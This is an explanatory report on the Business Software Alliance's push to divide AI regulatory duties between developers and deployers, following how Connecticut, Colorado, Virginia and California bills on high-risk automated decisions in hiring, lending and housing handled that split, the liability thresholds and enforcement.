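# BSA's proposal to divide duties between AI developers and deployers in US state law

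## What BSA proposed and why

The Business Software Alliance (BSA) is a trade association for companies that make business software. Since 2023 it has urged US states to regulate artificial intelligence by giving one set of duties to developers, the companies that build AI systems, and another to deployers, the companies that use them. The proposal concerns systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Legislators in Connecticut, Colorado and Virginia wrote bills that used the same two roles, and Colorado enacted one in 2024 and replaced it in 2026. People have disputed throughout whether this division gives each company the duties it can carry out or moves responsibility from the companies that build AI to their customers.

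BSA listed 44 members, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Workday, Salesforce, IBM and Oracle, in *Significant Concerns with Liability Regime and Definitions in SB 189*, a letter to a Colorado Senate committee chair on 5 May 2026. Kate Goodloe, a BSA managing director, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Kate Goodloe* (2025) that members supply technology to other businesses, so most of them are developers under BSA's proposal. When a bank buys a tool from a member, the bank has the deployer's duties and the member has the developer's. Members are also deployers when they use AI to screen their own job applicants, but they have a clear commercial interest in how the duties are divided. That interest doesn't make BSA's argument wrong, but it is a reason to check the argument carefully.

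### The basic terms

A consequential decision is one that significantly affects a person's access to things such as work, housing, credit, education, insurance or health care. A high-risk AI system is one that makes such a decision or is a substantial factor in making it. Bills differ on how much the system must contribute to the decision, and lobbyists fight hard over the threshold. California's AB 331, *Automated decision tools* (2023), an early bill of this kind, covered only tools that made the decision or were a "controlling factor" in it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *AB 331 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2023), took "controlling factor" to mean that the decision would have changed if the tool's output had been significantly different.

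The same bill counted the automatic allocation of tasks at work as a consequential decision. In a letter on the bill, BSA (2023) wanted a narrower definition. It argued that software that schedules shifts for fast-food workers should not carry the same duties as software that controls hiring.

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when the use of an AI system results in unlawful different treatment of, or impact on, a protected group. It can happen even if the system has no data on race or sex. *Confronting Bias*, BSA's 2021 framework for managing bias, gives the example of a lender whose system considers the type of laptop an applicant owns because it helps to predict repayment. Mac ownership correlates closely with race, so the system could disfavour applicants of one race.

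An impact assessment is a company's own written record of a system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards, not an independent audit. A duty of care is a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. In the 2026 letter, BSA gave the examples of a driver, who must avoid injuring pedestrians, and a doctor, who must act as a reasonably competent physician would. What is reasonable depends on the actor's role, expertise and resources. A company could complete a thorough impact assessment and still breach a duty of care if it recorded a serious risk and did nothing about it.

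### The March 2023 paper

On 16 March 2023 BSA published *AI Developers and Deployers*, a short position paper. It defines developers as those who "design, code, or produce" AI systems and deployers as those who use them. One company can be both, like the cybersecurity firm in BSA's example that writes software to monitor network traffic and then runs it on its own platforms. The paper does not define a middle role for a company that builds another company's model into its own product, which later debates called an "integrator".

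BSA asked legislators to require records from both sides for high-risk uses, with a "design evaluation" for developers and an "impact assessment" for deployers.

| What the developer should document | What the deployer should document |
|---|---|
| The system's intended purpose | The purpose for which the deployer means to use it |
| Known limitations | Transparency measures, including notices to the people affected |
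| An overview of the training data | Monitoring after deployment and safeguards for users, if applicable |
| How the developer evaluated the system before sale | How the system is evaluated, if applicable |
| Specific high risks, known or likely, and the steps taken against them | Specific high risks, known or likely, and the steps taken against them |

As the last row shows, BSA did expect developers to consider risk. But companies would keep these records themselves, and only "as appropriate". In the paper, BSA did not ask developers to give their records to deployers, or ask either company to send records to a regulator. It also did not address who pays when a system discriminates.

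The paper's main example is a bank that uses a tool to sort loan applications. The developer designs the tool, knows what data trained it and understands how its features work. BSA says that once the bank starts using the tool, the developer sees very little, never deals with applicants and has no say in who gets a loan. The bank talks to applicants, receives the sorted results, decides whom to approve and hears complaints. It can also have a loan officer review the results before it decides. BSA therefore considers the bank best placed to judge whether its lending is fair, and able to add safeguards.

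If the developer trained the tool on laptop type, the bank may never learn of it unless the developer tells it. The bank might notice that it is approving few applicants from one group, and it could override the tool or stop using it, but it would struggle to find the cause and probably could not repair the model. A different fault arises if the tool works well on the loans for which the developer tested it, but the bank uses it on another kind of loan in a region with a very different population. In that case the bank knows how it is using the tool, and no test before the sale would have caught the problem. BSA's example fits this second fault much better than the first, where the bank depends on what the developer discloses.

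A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce made a version of this point about AB 331, objecting that deployers might lack the technical knowledge to complete their assessments. The Assembly committee answered that the bill already required developers to share documentation, and suggested that the bill's author consider requiring more.

### The argument in steps

Stripped of the example, BSA's reasoning runs like this:

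1. A duty to deal with a risk should fall on the company that has the information and the control to deal with it.
2. Developers know a system's design and training data, but they generally do not see or control how customers use it.
3. Deployers know and control the actual use, but they generally did not make the design decisions.
4. So the law should give developers and deployers different duties.

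The factual premises are well supported. In *Deployers and developers*, Evangelos Razis, who managed public policy at Workday, made the same case on the company's behalf. He added that a developer that tests a tool on pooled data before sale can get a different result from a customer that tests it on its own applicants. A developer with thousands of customers cannot reproduce all of their conditions, so its assessment can't replace theirs.

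The second premise is weaker on control than on information, because developers partly decide how much control they have over later use. In its 2021 framework, BSA told developers to design products to reduce misuse, prohibit risky uses in their licence agreements, and give deployers enough documentation to do their own assessments. A developer that can do all this still has some control after the sale. It could also get information about later use through a contract that requires the bank to pass on complaints about the tool.

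The conclusion is only that developers and deployers should have different duties. Developers' duties could still be heavy or very light. Someone could accept all four steps and still want developers to pay for harm that their design choices caused. Most of the later fights in the states were about how heavy each side's duties should be, which the four steps do not settle.

### The precedent in privacy law

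BSA's preferred precedent is the distinction in privacy law between controllers, which decide how and why to use personal data, and processors, which handle the data for a controller, following its instructions. Goodloe illustrated this with a grocery store that collects information about its customers and keeps it in the cloud. The store is the controller because it decides what to collect and how to use it, and the cloud company is the processor. The store is therefore responsible for obtaining consent, giving notice and answering deletion requests, while the cloud company must keep the data confidential and secure and stay within its contract.

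Goodloe traced the distinction back more than 40 years and found it in all 20 comprehensive state privacy laws, although California uses the terms "business" and "service provider". State legislators who had recently passed a privacy law would have recognised it.

BSA's March 2023 paper used the precedent only to show that laws can sensibly assign duties by role. BSA's earlier paper on the European Commission's plans for AI, *AI for Europe*, went further and suggested adapting the distinction between controllers and processors to "AI deployers and AI developers". The deployer would correspond to the controller and the developer to the processor.

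Developers are an imperfect match for processors. The cloud company stores what the grocery store tells it to store, but a developer who sells a ready-made loan tool has usually decided what the tool predicts, and from which data, before any bank signs a contract. Goodloe noted that a processor that starts deciding for itself why and how to process data should be treated as a controller. By that test, the developer of a ready-made tool looks rather like a controller when it comes to design. The precedent is good evidence that two roles with separate duties can work in practice, but much weaker evidence that a developer's duties should be as limited as a processor's.

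### Where the division came from

The division between developers and deployers predates 2023, and BSA probably did not invent it. By June 2020, when BSA (2020) responded to the European Commission's white paper on AI, the Commission was already writing about developers and deployers and held that each obligation should go to whoever was best placed to address the risk. That September, BSA (2020) recommended allocating risk to "either the AI developer or AI deployer", and compared this to data protection.

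The early versions were also more flexible. BSA wrote in *Confronting Bias* that many of the responsibilities could not be assigned in the abstract because they depended on how the developer supplied the model. If every customer received the same fixed model, the developer would be responsible for most of the risk management. If customers could retrain the model on their own data, the developer and customer would share that responsibility. They would also share it if the developer built a custom model from the customer's data, but most of the obligations would then fall on the customer.

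BSA brought this approach to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, while NIST was writing a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. On 29 April, in comments titled *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), BSA asked NIST to treat developers and deployers as separate groups that might overlap. It also advised against "any bright lines" between their responsibilities, and said the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, took a similar approach. BSA repeated the advice on 28 September in *Comments on NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), and also proposed that NIST add a sentence describing deployers as "responsible for contextual decisions" about how they use AI systems.

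The March 2023 paper, published six months later, dropped the sliding scale. Under the 2021 framework, the developer would have kept most of the responsibility for managing the model's risks if the bank in the loan example had bought the same fixed tool as every other bank. BSA may have simplified its approach because a statute has to specify who must comply, but the change removed the case in which BSA had assigned the most responsibility to its own members.

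Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced California's AB 331 on 30 January 2023, before BSA's paper, but that version only declared an intent to legislate on four principles and did not mention developers or deployers. Those roles first appeared in the amended text of 16 March, the same day as BSA's paper. Under the bill, a developer "designs, codes, or produces" a tool, the same three verbs in the same order as BSA's. Developers had to give deployers documentation on intended uses, known limitations, training data and evaluation before sale, which covers most of BSA's list for developers. The match suggests contact or a common source, but neither document shows who supplied the language. The Assembly committee traced the bill's principles to the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* of October 2022, and did not list BSA as a supporter or an opponent.

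AB 331 was nonetheless tougher than BSA's paper. It required both developers and deployers to send their assessments to the state's Civil Rights Department, and it let individuals sue either one. Only deployers faced an outright ban on using a tool in a way that contributed to discrimination. By 15 May, when BSA wrote its letter, amendments had changed the bill so that individuals could sue only deployers, and only for violating that ban. BSA praised the separate roles, cited its own paper, and asked legislators to remove the remaining right to sue and the automatic filing of assessments. It objected to the lawsuits partly because companies facing them would turn to "secondary business-on-business litigation" to shift the obligations onto one another. For example, a bank that lost in court could sue its software supplier. The bill failed on 1 February 2024.

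Meanwhile, BSA was promoting the division to federal and state lawmakers. On 12 September 2023 its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, urged a US Senate subcommittee to pass a law now. In *Testimony of Victoria Espinel* (2023), she called for risk management programmes, annual impact assessments for high-risk uses and separate requirements for developers and deployers. On 29 September BSA presented *AI Snapshot* (2023) to the National Conference of State Legislatures, with a slide on the "distinct roles" of developers and deployers. Workday, a BSA member, was also lobbying in state capitals with its own model bill, which The Record later obtained (*How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*).

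## Connecticut SB 2 and the Colorado AI Act in 2024

State Senator James Maroney of Connecticut, the lead sponsor of a data privacy law that many states later copied, wanted states' AI bills to be similar too and had convened a working group of legislators from several states. Razis named Connecticut, Virginia, Texas and Colorado among the states involved. As part of Workday's lobbying, an executive presented the company's approach to the group on 1 March 2024, The Record reported.

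Workday had marked its model bill confidential, but it had apparently shared copies widely with legislators and their aides. The Record found language closely resembling the draft's central elements in bills introduced that January and February in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington. Maroney said he had considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the draft, and key language in the Connecticut bill matched the draft almost word for word. Workday said it had not lobbied on AI governance in Illinois or Rhode Island, so legislators there may have taken the wording from another state's bill.

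The draft was Workday's. It divided duties between developers and deployers, as BSA's papers did, but The Record reported no role for BSA in writing or circulating it. Workday may not have invented all of the language, since the draft's most disputed phrase, "controlling factor", was already in California's AB 331 in 2023.

### The "controlling factor" dispute

Under Workday's wording, the law would apply only to a tool that a company had specifically developed and marketed, or modified, to be the controlling factor in a consequential decision. Suppose a tool ranks 500 job applicants and a recruiter interviews the top 20. The employer could argue that the tool was not the controlling factor because the recruiter chose whom to hire, even though nobody read the other 480 applications.

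Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told The Record that the phrase created "a loophole that swallows the entire law". Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, added that an employer that claimed the exemption would not even have to tell workers it was using AI. Workday replied that the law should distinguish decisions that AI controls from those made by an informed person who uses its output and remains accountable. That is a real difference, but the employer would decide for itself which kind of decision it was making.

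New York City's experience gives the critics some support. Its Local Law 144 requires an annual bias audit of hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers must publish the results. *U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024), a survey for the Future of Privacy Forum, reports that researchers checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Testimony in Support of Connecticut S.B. 2* (2025) notes that the researchers partly blamed definitions that let employers decide whether the law covered them. Some of the 391 may not have used such tools, so the figures do not measure evasion. But an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law, which was Tsukayama's complaint.

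Critics also objected that companies would assess themselves. Scherer said that an auditor is at least in theory impartial, while a company assessing its own system has a conflict of interest. Workday called impact assessments a "tried and tested tool", and they are familiar from privacy law, but that does not remove the conflict of interest. Local Law 144 suggests that audits alone would not have solved the problem either, because employers that decide a law does not apply to them do not commission the audits it requires.

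Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected that the bills gave workers no right to sue, although most people expect to have one when they face discrimination at work. Workday pointed out that California's new bill would put the attorney general and the Civil Rights Department in charge of compliance. Critics doubted that such offices had the staff or expertise to monitor every workplace. Workers could still sue under older discrimination laws, as one applicant was already doing against Workday, but they could not enforce the new duties themselves.

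Rice and colleagues reported that industry groups also worried about the threshold, arguing that a law covering any tool that "facilitates" a decision could reach spreadsheets and scheduling software. Connecticut legislators sought a compromise. The committee text of SB 2, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), used "controlling factor", but a summary by the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) shows that the bill used "substantial factor" by 25 April. Colorado adopted the new term, but Rice and colleagues found that industry thought it unclear and civil society groups thought it too weak.

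### The duties in the Colorado Act

Colorado enacted *Senate Bill 24-205*, the Colorado AI Act, in May 2024 and became the first state to write the developer and deployer roles into AI law. The Act defined a substantial factor as an AI output that assists in making a consequential decision and can alter the outcome. The output of the ranking tool described above would have met this definition. The main duties were to start on 1 February 2026, but legislators postponed that date and later replaced the Act.

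| Duty | Developer | Deployer | BSA's March 2023 lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | Protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of discrimination arising from the system's "intended and contracted uses" | Protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of discrimination | Goes beyond them |
| Documents | Give deployers information on uses, training data, limitations, testing and safeguards, and what they need for an impact assessment | No matching duty | Contents largely match; handing them over goes beyond |
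| Risk management programme | No matching duty | Run one and update it regularly | Goes beyond them |
| Impact assessment | No matching duty | Complete one at least annually, and within 90 days of a substantial modification | Matches; the timetable goes beyond |
| Public statement | List the types of high-risk system it offers and explain how it manages their risks | Do the same for the systems it uses, and describe the information it collects | Goes beyond them |
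| Notice to the attorney general | Report risks within 90 days of learning that the system has caused discrimination, and tell known deployers | Report discrimination within 90 days of discovering it | Goes beyond them |
| Dealings with consumers | No matching duty for consequential decisions | Give notice before a decision; after an adverse one, give reasons and a chance to correct data and appeal | BSA listed notices only as something to document; the rest goes beyond |

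The Act therefore differed from BSA's paper. Some of its additions, risk management programmes and annual assessments, were ones BSA had requested in Espinel's testimony of September 2023. The duty of care and the compulsory reports gave developers more obligations than the paper had proposed. Deployers still had most of the recurring work, and their duty of care extended beyond the uses the developer intended.

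Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, which created no private right to sue. In an enforcement case, the court would presume that a company had used reasonable care if it had followed its part of the Act and any rules from the attorney general. The attorney general would then have to rebut that presumption. The Act did not specify how much evidence this would take, although it let the attorney general write rules on the presumption. The presumption applied only in the attorney general's own cases, so a rejected applicant who sued under an older discrimination law would not face it.

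EPIC objected to a similar presumption in Connecticut's 2025 bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail free" card because most of the required steps were documentation. That overstates the protection, since the attorney general could still win with evidence that a company had ignored a serious risk, but the presumption does favour companies that are good at paperwork.

### One employer and one hiring tool

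Suppose a Colorado retailer with 300 employees buys a tool that scores job applications. Before the retailer uses it, the developer must explain what the tool is for, what kind of data trained it, how the developer tested it for discrimination and how the retailer should monitor it. The retailer uses this material to write its impact assessment, sets up a risk management programme and tells applicants that it uses AI. If the retailer rejects an applicant, it must explain how much the score contributed to the decision and where the data came from. The applicant can correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

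Six months later the retailer discovers that the tool unlawfully marks down older applicants. It has 90 days to notify the attorney general, but the Act does not require it to notify the developer. If it sends the developer a credible report, the developer has 90 days to warn the attorney general and every other customer it knows of. This only partly fixes the weakness in BSA's loan example, where the bank might never learn about a design fault, because a developer can withhold trade secrets without telling the retailer that it has done so.

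A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees could have skipped the risk programme, the impact assessment and the public statement if it did not train the tool on its own data, kept to the disclosed uses and passed on any suitable assessment from the developer. It would still have owed applicants reasonable care, notice and an appeal. Razis of Workday objected to this exemption, arguing that a developer's assessment can't replace a customer's and that employers can't delegate their existing duty not to discriminate to a supplier. Both points are sound, though Workday also had an interest in customers doing their own assessments rather than relying on its assessments.

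A deployer such as the retailer would also become a developer if it deliberately changed the tool in a way that created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. Some banks, the deployers in BSA's usual example, would have had little to do under the Act, because it treated a bank as compliant if regulators already examined the bank under equivalent AI rules that required regular audits and action against discrimination.

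### How Connecticut's text differed

Connecticut's 2024 committee text had the same structure and many of the same sentences, including a duty of care and a presumption for each role. Apart from the threshold, the main differences were these:

- Developers had to guard against all foreseeable risks of discrimination, not only those from intended and contracted uses.
- Developers could withhold any "confidential or proprietary information", a wider exception than Colorado's.
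- Deployers had to review their systems annually but did not have to repeat the full impact assessment unless someone substantially modified the system.
- Deployers had to notify consumers, but the section on their duties gave consumers no right to correct data or appeal.
- The definitions of both roles included companies that made or used generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

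Connecticut's bill was stricter on developers than Colorado's act in one respect and more lenient in another. It was mostly more lenient on deployers, although its main list of duties had no exemption for small employers.

### BSA's reactions

BSA (2024) welcomed the Connecticut bill on 22 February but asked Maroney to refine its scope and clarify each role's obligations. Six days later, Craig Albright, BSA's senior vice president for US government relations, repeated the request to Politico (Culhane 2024, *BSA Voices Support and Offers Feedback to CT AI Bill*). By 24 April, BSA was calling the revised bill's approach "generally workable" in *Connecticut AI Bill Takes Workable Approach* (2024). It praised the bill for giving obligations to both developers and deployers, and for requiring impact assessments and risk management programmes.

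BSA was less enthusiastic about Colorado's bill. In *Colorado AI Bill Requires Continued Work to Implement* (8 May 2024), it approved of the same tools but said that parts of the bill did not reflect the roles of different businesses in the "AI value chain", the series of companies that build, adapt and use a system. It hoped that the attorney general's rules would improve matters.

BSA was more specific in *Perspectives on AI Regulation* (2024), its slides for a Colorado AI task force on 16 September. It liked the Act's focus on high-risk uses, separate roles for developers and deployers, impact assessments, risk programmes and exclusive enforcement by the attorney general. It wanted clearer definitions of high-risk AI and substantial modification, because the Act might cover many companies that did not develop high-risk systems. It also questioned the reporting duties, which depended on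 developers and deployers staying in contact after the sale, and asked how the new consumer rights would fit with privacy law.

BSA's 18 December markup of the Act, *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), made substantial changes, although they were called "clarification" in the slides. It deleted the duty of both developers and deployers to notify the attorney general, along with the developer's duty to warn other customers. In the hiring example, a second employer using the same tool might never learn what the retailer had found. The attorney general could still demand documents, but would have to know there was a reason to ask for them.

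BSA's wording would also have limited "high-risk" to systems that a company had designed or modified "with the intended purpose of making" a consequential decision. A developer could then have argued that its scoring tool was only meant to inform a recruiter, and so was not high-risk. This would have reopened much the same loophole as the phrase "controlling factor", which BSA did not use.

Other parts of the rewrite are harder to reconcile with the charge that BSA was moving responsibility to customers. BSA kept the developer's duty of care and nearly all of the documents that developers owed to deployers. It also added a rule making deployers responsible only for the risks they introduced and the information they held. Under that rule, the retailer could have argued that it was not responsible for a bias the developer had built in. The same limit applied to developers that modified an existing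 high-risk system, but not to companies that designed one from scratch. On this evidence, BSA was trying to reduce the number of systems covered and remove automatic reporting, while keeping the developer's basic duty for the remaining systems.

### Connecticut after 2024

SB 2 did not become law in 2024, and Maroney reintroduced it the next year. The 2025 version added integrators as a third role and was to take effect in October 2026. It was weaker than Colorado's Act in some ways. A developer had to notify the attorney general only after its system had caused discrimination against at least 1,000 consumers, according to a Connecticut General Assembly analysis (2025). EPIC pointed out that an AI output counted as a substantial factor only if it "alters the outcome", while under Colorado's Act it only had to be capable of doing so. EPIC still supported the bill, but asked for a right to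 sue and for a full ban on algorithmic discrimination instead of the duty of care.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025) summarizes testimony from BSA and Workday, which largely agreed. BSA supported separate roles for developers and deployers and enforcement by the attorney general alone, and suggested refining the definitions. Workday supported the duties of care and the presumptions, but asked for a narrower definition of "substantial factor". It also wanted to remove a requirement that developers disclose the results of customers' ongoing testing, because developers often cannot see that data.

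The ACLU of Connecticut complained that companies only had to complete an impact assessment, not fix the discrimination it revealed. That was true of the assessment requirement. The duty of care was supposed to cover companies that failed to act, but the presumption would have made that duty harder to enforce.

Many of the bill's opponents worried about its effect on deployers. According to the Hartford Business Journal, Chris Davis of the Connecticut Business & Industry Association (CBIA) testified that assessments and risk programmes would impose substantial costs on small businesses, and that many might give up useful AI tools. Daniel O'Keefe, the state's commissioner of economic development, argued that existing law covered discrimination and that companies might leave the state rather than comply. Governor Ned Lamont's administration proposed its own AI bill, SB 1249, according to CBIA's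 *Lawmakers Advance AI Regulatory Bills*.

The General Law Committee approved SB 2 on 21 March 2025 and the Senate's Democratic leaders supported it, but it did not become law, most likely because the administration resisted it. Dividing the duties between developers and deployers satisfied much of the software industry but did not reassure the local businesses that would have been deployers.

Lamont signed a different law, SB 5 (Public Act 26-15), on 27 May 2026 (Evans, Ghavi and colleagues, *Connecticut’s New AI Law Mandates Disclosure of Automated Employment-Related Decision Technology*, 2026). He wrote it with Maroney and Attorney General William Tong, according to *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, 2026). Most of the law concerns subjects such as social media and chatbots. Its rules on automated decisions cover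 employment and prioritise disclosure over design or audit requirements (ArentFox Schiff, *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5*).

Employers that start using a covered tool on or after 1 October 2027 must notify employees and applicants, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. According to a summary on LexBlog, the notice must name the tool, explain its purpose and the type of decision involved, and say what personal data it analyses, where the data comes from and how the tool assesses it. Developers that sell or configure a tool for employment decisions must give employers the information they need for these notices. Developers can withhold trade secrets but must tell the employer what they are withholding and why, which Colorado's 2024 Act did not require, according to the law firm FordHarrison's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Transparency Requirements for Employers*.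 The developer and employer can also agree by contract that the developer will give the notices.

The law can cover a tool if the employer relies on its output and that output is more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor in the decision, according to Mondaq's *Connecticut Passes Legislation Regulating the Use of AI in Employment Decisions*. This low threshold is much closer to what critics of "controlling factor" had wanted. But the law excludes decisions about scheduling, as BSA had urged California to do in 2023, and it attaches far lighter duties to the tools it covers.

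Again, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and may give employers and developers 60 days to correct violations that occur before the end of 2027, the law firm Robinson Cole reported. The law also bars employers from using their reliance on AI as a defence to discrimination complaints under the state's employment law, FordHarrison noted. An employer that buys a biased tool is therefore still answerable to the applicants it rejects, while the developer's main duty under these rules is to supply information.

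## Virginia HB 2094 and the companies between developer and deployer

Delegate Michelle Maldonado introduced HB 2094, the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act, in January 2025, and the Virginia General Assembly passed it on 20 February, according to Williams Mullen's *Virginia's High-Risk AI Developer and Deployer Act Awaits Governor's Signature* (2025). Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on 24 March. If he had signed it, Virginia would have been the second state, after Colorado, with a law of this kind.

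### How the bill changed

As Maldonado introduced it, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025) imposed a duty of care only on deployers. It required developers only to label AI-generated content and supply documents. A House committee added a duty of care for developers in its version of 27 January, and a Senate committee's draft dated 12 February narrowed that duty.

| Subject | Introduced, 8 January | House committee, 27 January | Final text |
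|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty of care | None | Covers all known or foreseeable risks of discrimination | Covers only risks from "intended and contracted uses" |
| What developers must disclose about data | How they governed training data and checked it for bias | A short summary of how they checked data sources for bias | Not on the list |
| Independent audit | None | A deployer needs one to benefit from the presumption of reasonable care | None |
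| Companies in the middle | Integrators and distributors | Integrators | None |
| Reasons and appeal for consumers | After any adverse decision | After any adverse decision | Only if the decision used data the consumer had not supplied directly |

Developers ended up with a heavier general duty than they had in January, but no longer had an explicit duty to tell customers about their data. The people affected by the decisions lost more. The audit rule would have addressed the complaint, also made in Connecticut, that companies were assessing themselves. But it was oddly designed, because a deployer's legal protection depended on whether the developer had hired an auditor.

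### The duties in the final text

The final text, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), shared Colorado's limit on the developer's duty of care. Suppose a developer sells a tool for scoring warehouse applicants, and an employer uses it to choose managers, which the contract does not allow. The developer would owe no duty of care for any resulting bias, even if it could have foreseen the misuse. This is fair when the customer's use causes the problem, but the developer could partly limit its own duty because it describes the product and often drafts the contract.

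Developers also had to tell customers about the system's purpose, limitations, evaluation and known risks, and give them what they needed for an impact assessment. In its 2023 paper, BSA also wanted developers to document their training data, which Virginia's list did not include. A customer could still have asked for details of the data under a catch-all rule covering documents it reasonably needed to understand and monitor the system. A developer that withheld a trade secret had to say so and explain why.

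A deployer had more to do:

- It owed reasonable care against all known or foreseeable risks of discrimination, not only those from intended uses.
- It had to run a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of NIST's framework or a comparable standard.
- It had to complete an impact assessment before first using the system and before relying on a significant update.
- It had to tell consumers about the system, including which personal characteristics it measured, by the time the system interacted with them.
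- After some adverse decisions, it had to give reasons and allow the consumer to correct data and appeal, with human review where practicable.

The last two duties were weaker than they looked. Consumer Reports (2025) pointed out that a housing applicant usually deals with the landlord, not with the landlord's software, so the duty to give notice might never arise. If software rejected a job applicant based only on the résumé they had submitted, the employer would not have had to explain the decision or hear an appeal.

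A deployer that deliberately changed a system in a way that created a new material risk of discrimination would have taken on the developer's documentation duties. Those duties had an exception for systems that a company did not supply to anyone outside its own corporate group, so an employer that retrained a tool only for its own hiring would probably have owed little extra documentation. Its own duty of care would still have covered the new risk.

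Where several developers contributed directly to a system, each was responsible only for its own contribution. This protects a company that supplied a sound component from liability for another company's faulty one. It works less well if two components are harmless separately and discriminate only in combination, since each developer could say its own part was fine.

Only the attorney general could enforce the bill, so rejected applicants could not sue under it. The penalty was up to $1,000 for each violation, or between $1,000 and $10,000 for a wilful one, plus legal costs. Before suing, the attorney general had to consider whether the company could fix the violation, and could give it 45 days to do so. A company also had a defence if it found and fixed its own violation within 45 days, notified the attorney general, showed that it had mitigated any harm and otherwise complied with the bill.

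A court would have presumed that a system conforming to NIST's voluntary framework met the bill's related requirements and, in turn, that a company meeting those requirements had used reasonable care. The attorney general could have rebutted the second presumption, but would have needed evidence from inside the company, and the company could have redacted its trade secrets even during an investigation.

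A bank with a loan tool, BSA's usual example, might have been entirely exempt. The final text treated a bank as compliant if a regulator had jurisdiction over it under any published guidance on high-risk AI. The January version had required that guidance to be as strict as the bill and to include regular audits. The final text also extended the exemption to banks' service providers, which might have included the tool's developer.

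### The "principal basis" test

All of these duties applied only to high-risk systems. Such a system had to be "specifically intended" to make a consequential decision autonomously or to be a substantial factor in one. An AI output could be a substantial factor only if it was the "principal basis" for the decision. The bill defined "principal basis" as using the output without human review or involvement, or without "meaningful consideration by a human".

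In the earlier example, a tool ranks 500 job applicants. If a recruiter opens every application, weighs the score against the résumé and then decides whom to interview, the score is not the principal basis for the decision, even if it changes the recruiter's mind about many applicants. A tool intended for that use falls outside the bill, so the employer needs no risk programme or impact assessment, and the developer owes the employer no documents. Colorado's Act would have covered the same tool.

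If the recruiter reads only the top 20 applications, the software has in effect rejected the other 480 people without human review. The case for applying the bill would then be much stronger, but the employer could argue that the developer never intended the tool to reject anyone, and that ranking was only a "preparatory task", which the bill excluded. If the recruiter clicked "reject" 480 times without reading anything, a human would be involved but would not have meaningfully considered the scores. The definition did not make clear whether a decision had to lack both human involvement and meaningful consideration, or only one of them.

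The test did give employers a reason to have people review applications properly, which many applicants would want. But careful review does not reveal why a score is low. Consumer Reports described a résumé screener that had identified playing high school lacrosse and being named Jared as the two best predictors of job performance. A recruiter who sees only the final score could consider it carefully and never discover this. The developer could have found the fault by testing, but the bill would not have required it to look for such faults if it had designed the tool for recruiters who consider the scores.

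Consumer Reports also warned that a developer could avoid the bill by marketing its tool as "assisting" decisions, and that employers could quietly decide they were exempt, as they could under New York City's hiring law.

It was unclear whether the bill protected job applicants. It covered decisions about "access to employment", but its definition of a consumer excluded anyone acting in an employment context. Ogletree Deakins thought the bill appeared to cover applicants. Employees seeking a promotion had a weaker claim to coverage.

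### Integrators

Many products involve a third company besides the developer and the deployer. MultiState's *AI Policy Defined* (2025) gives the example of a human resources software company that embeds another firm's résumé-scoring model in its own applicant-tracking system. The software company is an integrator. It did not train the model and does not decide whom to hire, so it is not clearly a developer or a deployer.

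The technology companies Peraton, Alteryx, Salesforce, Twilio, Box and Kyndryl raised this problem in a letter to the US House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence on 17 October (Peraton, 2024). They wrote that the debate had centred on developers and deployers, while companies like theirs often neither built their own generative models nor dealt directly with consumers. They wanted any regulation to define the different roles before assigning duties, and offered to suggest legislative language. They did not say what an integrator's duties should be. Salesforce is also a BSA member.

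Maldonado's original bill did include integrators, who had to adopt a policy limiting how customers could use the system, tell customers whose AI was inside the product, and disclose whether they had retrained it. The House committee's version also required integrators to pass the developer's documents on to the deployer. An integrator that substantially modified the system became the developer of that modification, and the original developer was no longer responsible for it. This arrangement was sensible for the résumé example because the employer would have known whose model it was using and received the model developer's documents.

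The integrator role was absent from the Senate committee's draft of 12 February and did not return, for reasons that are unclear. The software industry did not agree on the extra terms. In *Testimony of Bethany Abbate on Behalf of the Software Information Industry Association*, Abbate (2025) urged legislators to use the same terms everywhere and noted that some proposals had introduced "distributor" and "integrator".

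The deletion left a gap. The final text required a developer to supply documents when it provided a system to a deployer or another developer. If the human resources company only plugged in a finished scoring model, it was arguably neither a deployer nor a developer, so the documents might never have reached the employer that had to write the impact assessment. If it had turned a general language model into a résumé scorer, it would probably have counted as the developer. A court might have closed the gap by treating every such company as a developer, since the bill called for a broad reading of its consumer protections, but companies would not have known until a court ruled.

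The committee version of Connecticut's 2025 bill instead gave integrators their own duty of care and required them to sign a contract with the developer stating which of the two would supply the documents that deployers needed. A developer with more bargaining power could have pushed this work onto the integrator. The developer would still have kept its duty of care, however, and would have lost its presumption of reasonable care if the integrator failed to comply.

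Senator Maroney and eight colleagues later offered an amendment in the Connecticut General Assembly to replace the whole bill. The amendment had no integrator category, and its rules on high-risk systems applied only to deployers, which still had to give notices, reasons and a chance to correct data. An employer would have had to explain the tool's part in a rejection, even though those rules did not require anyone to explain the tool to the employer.

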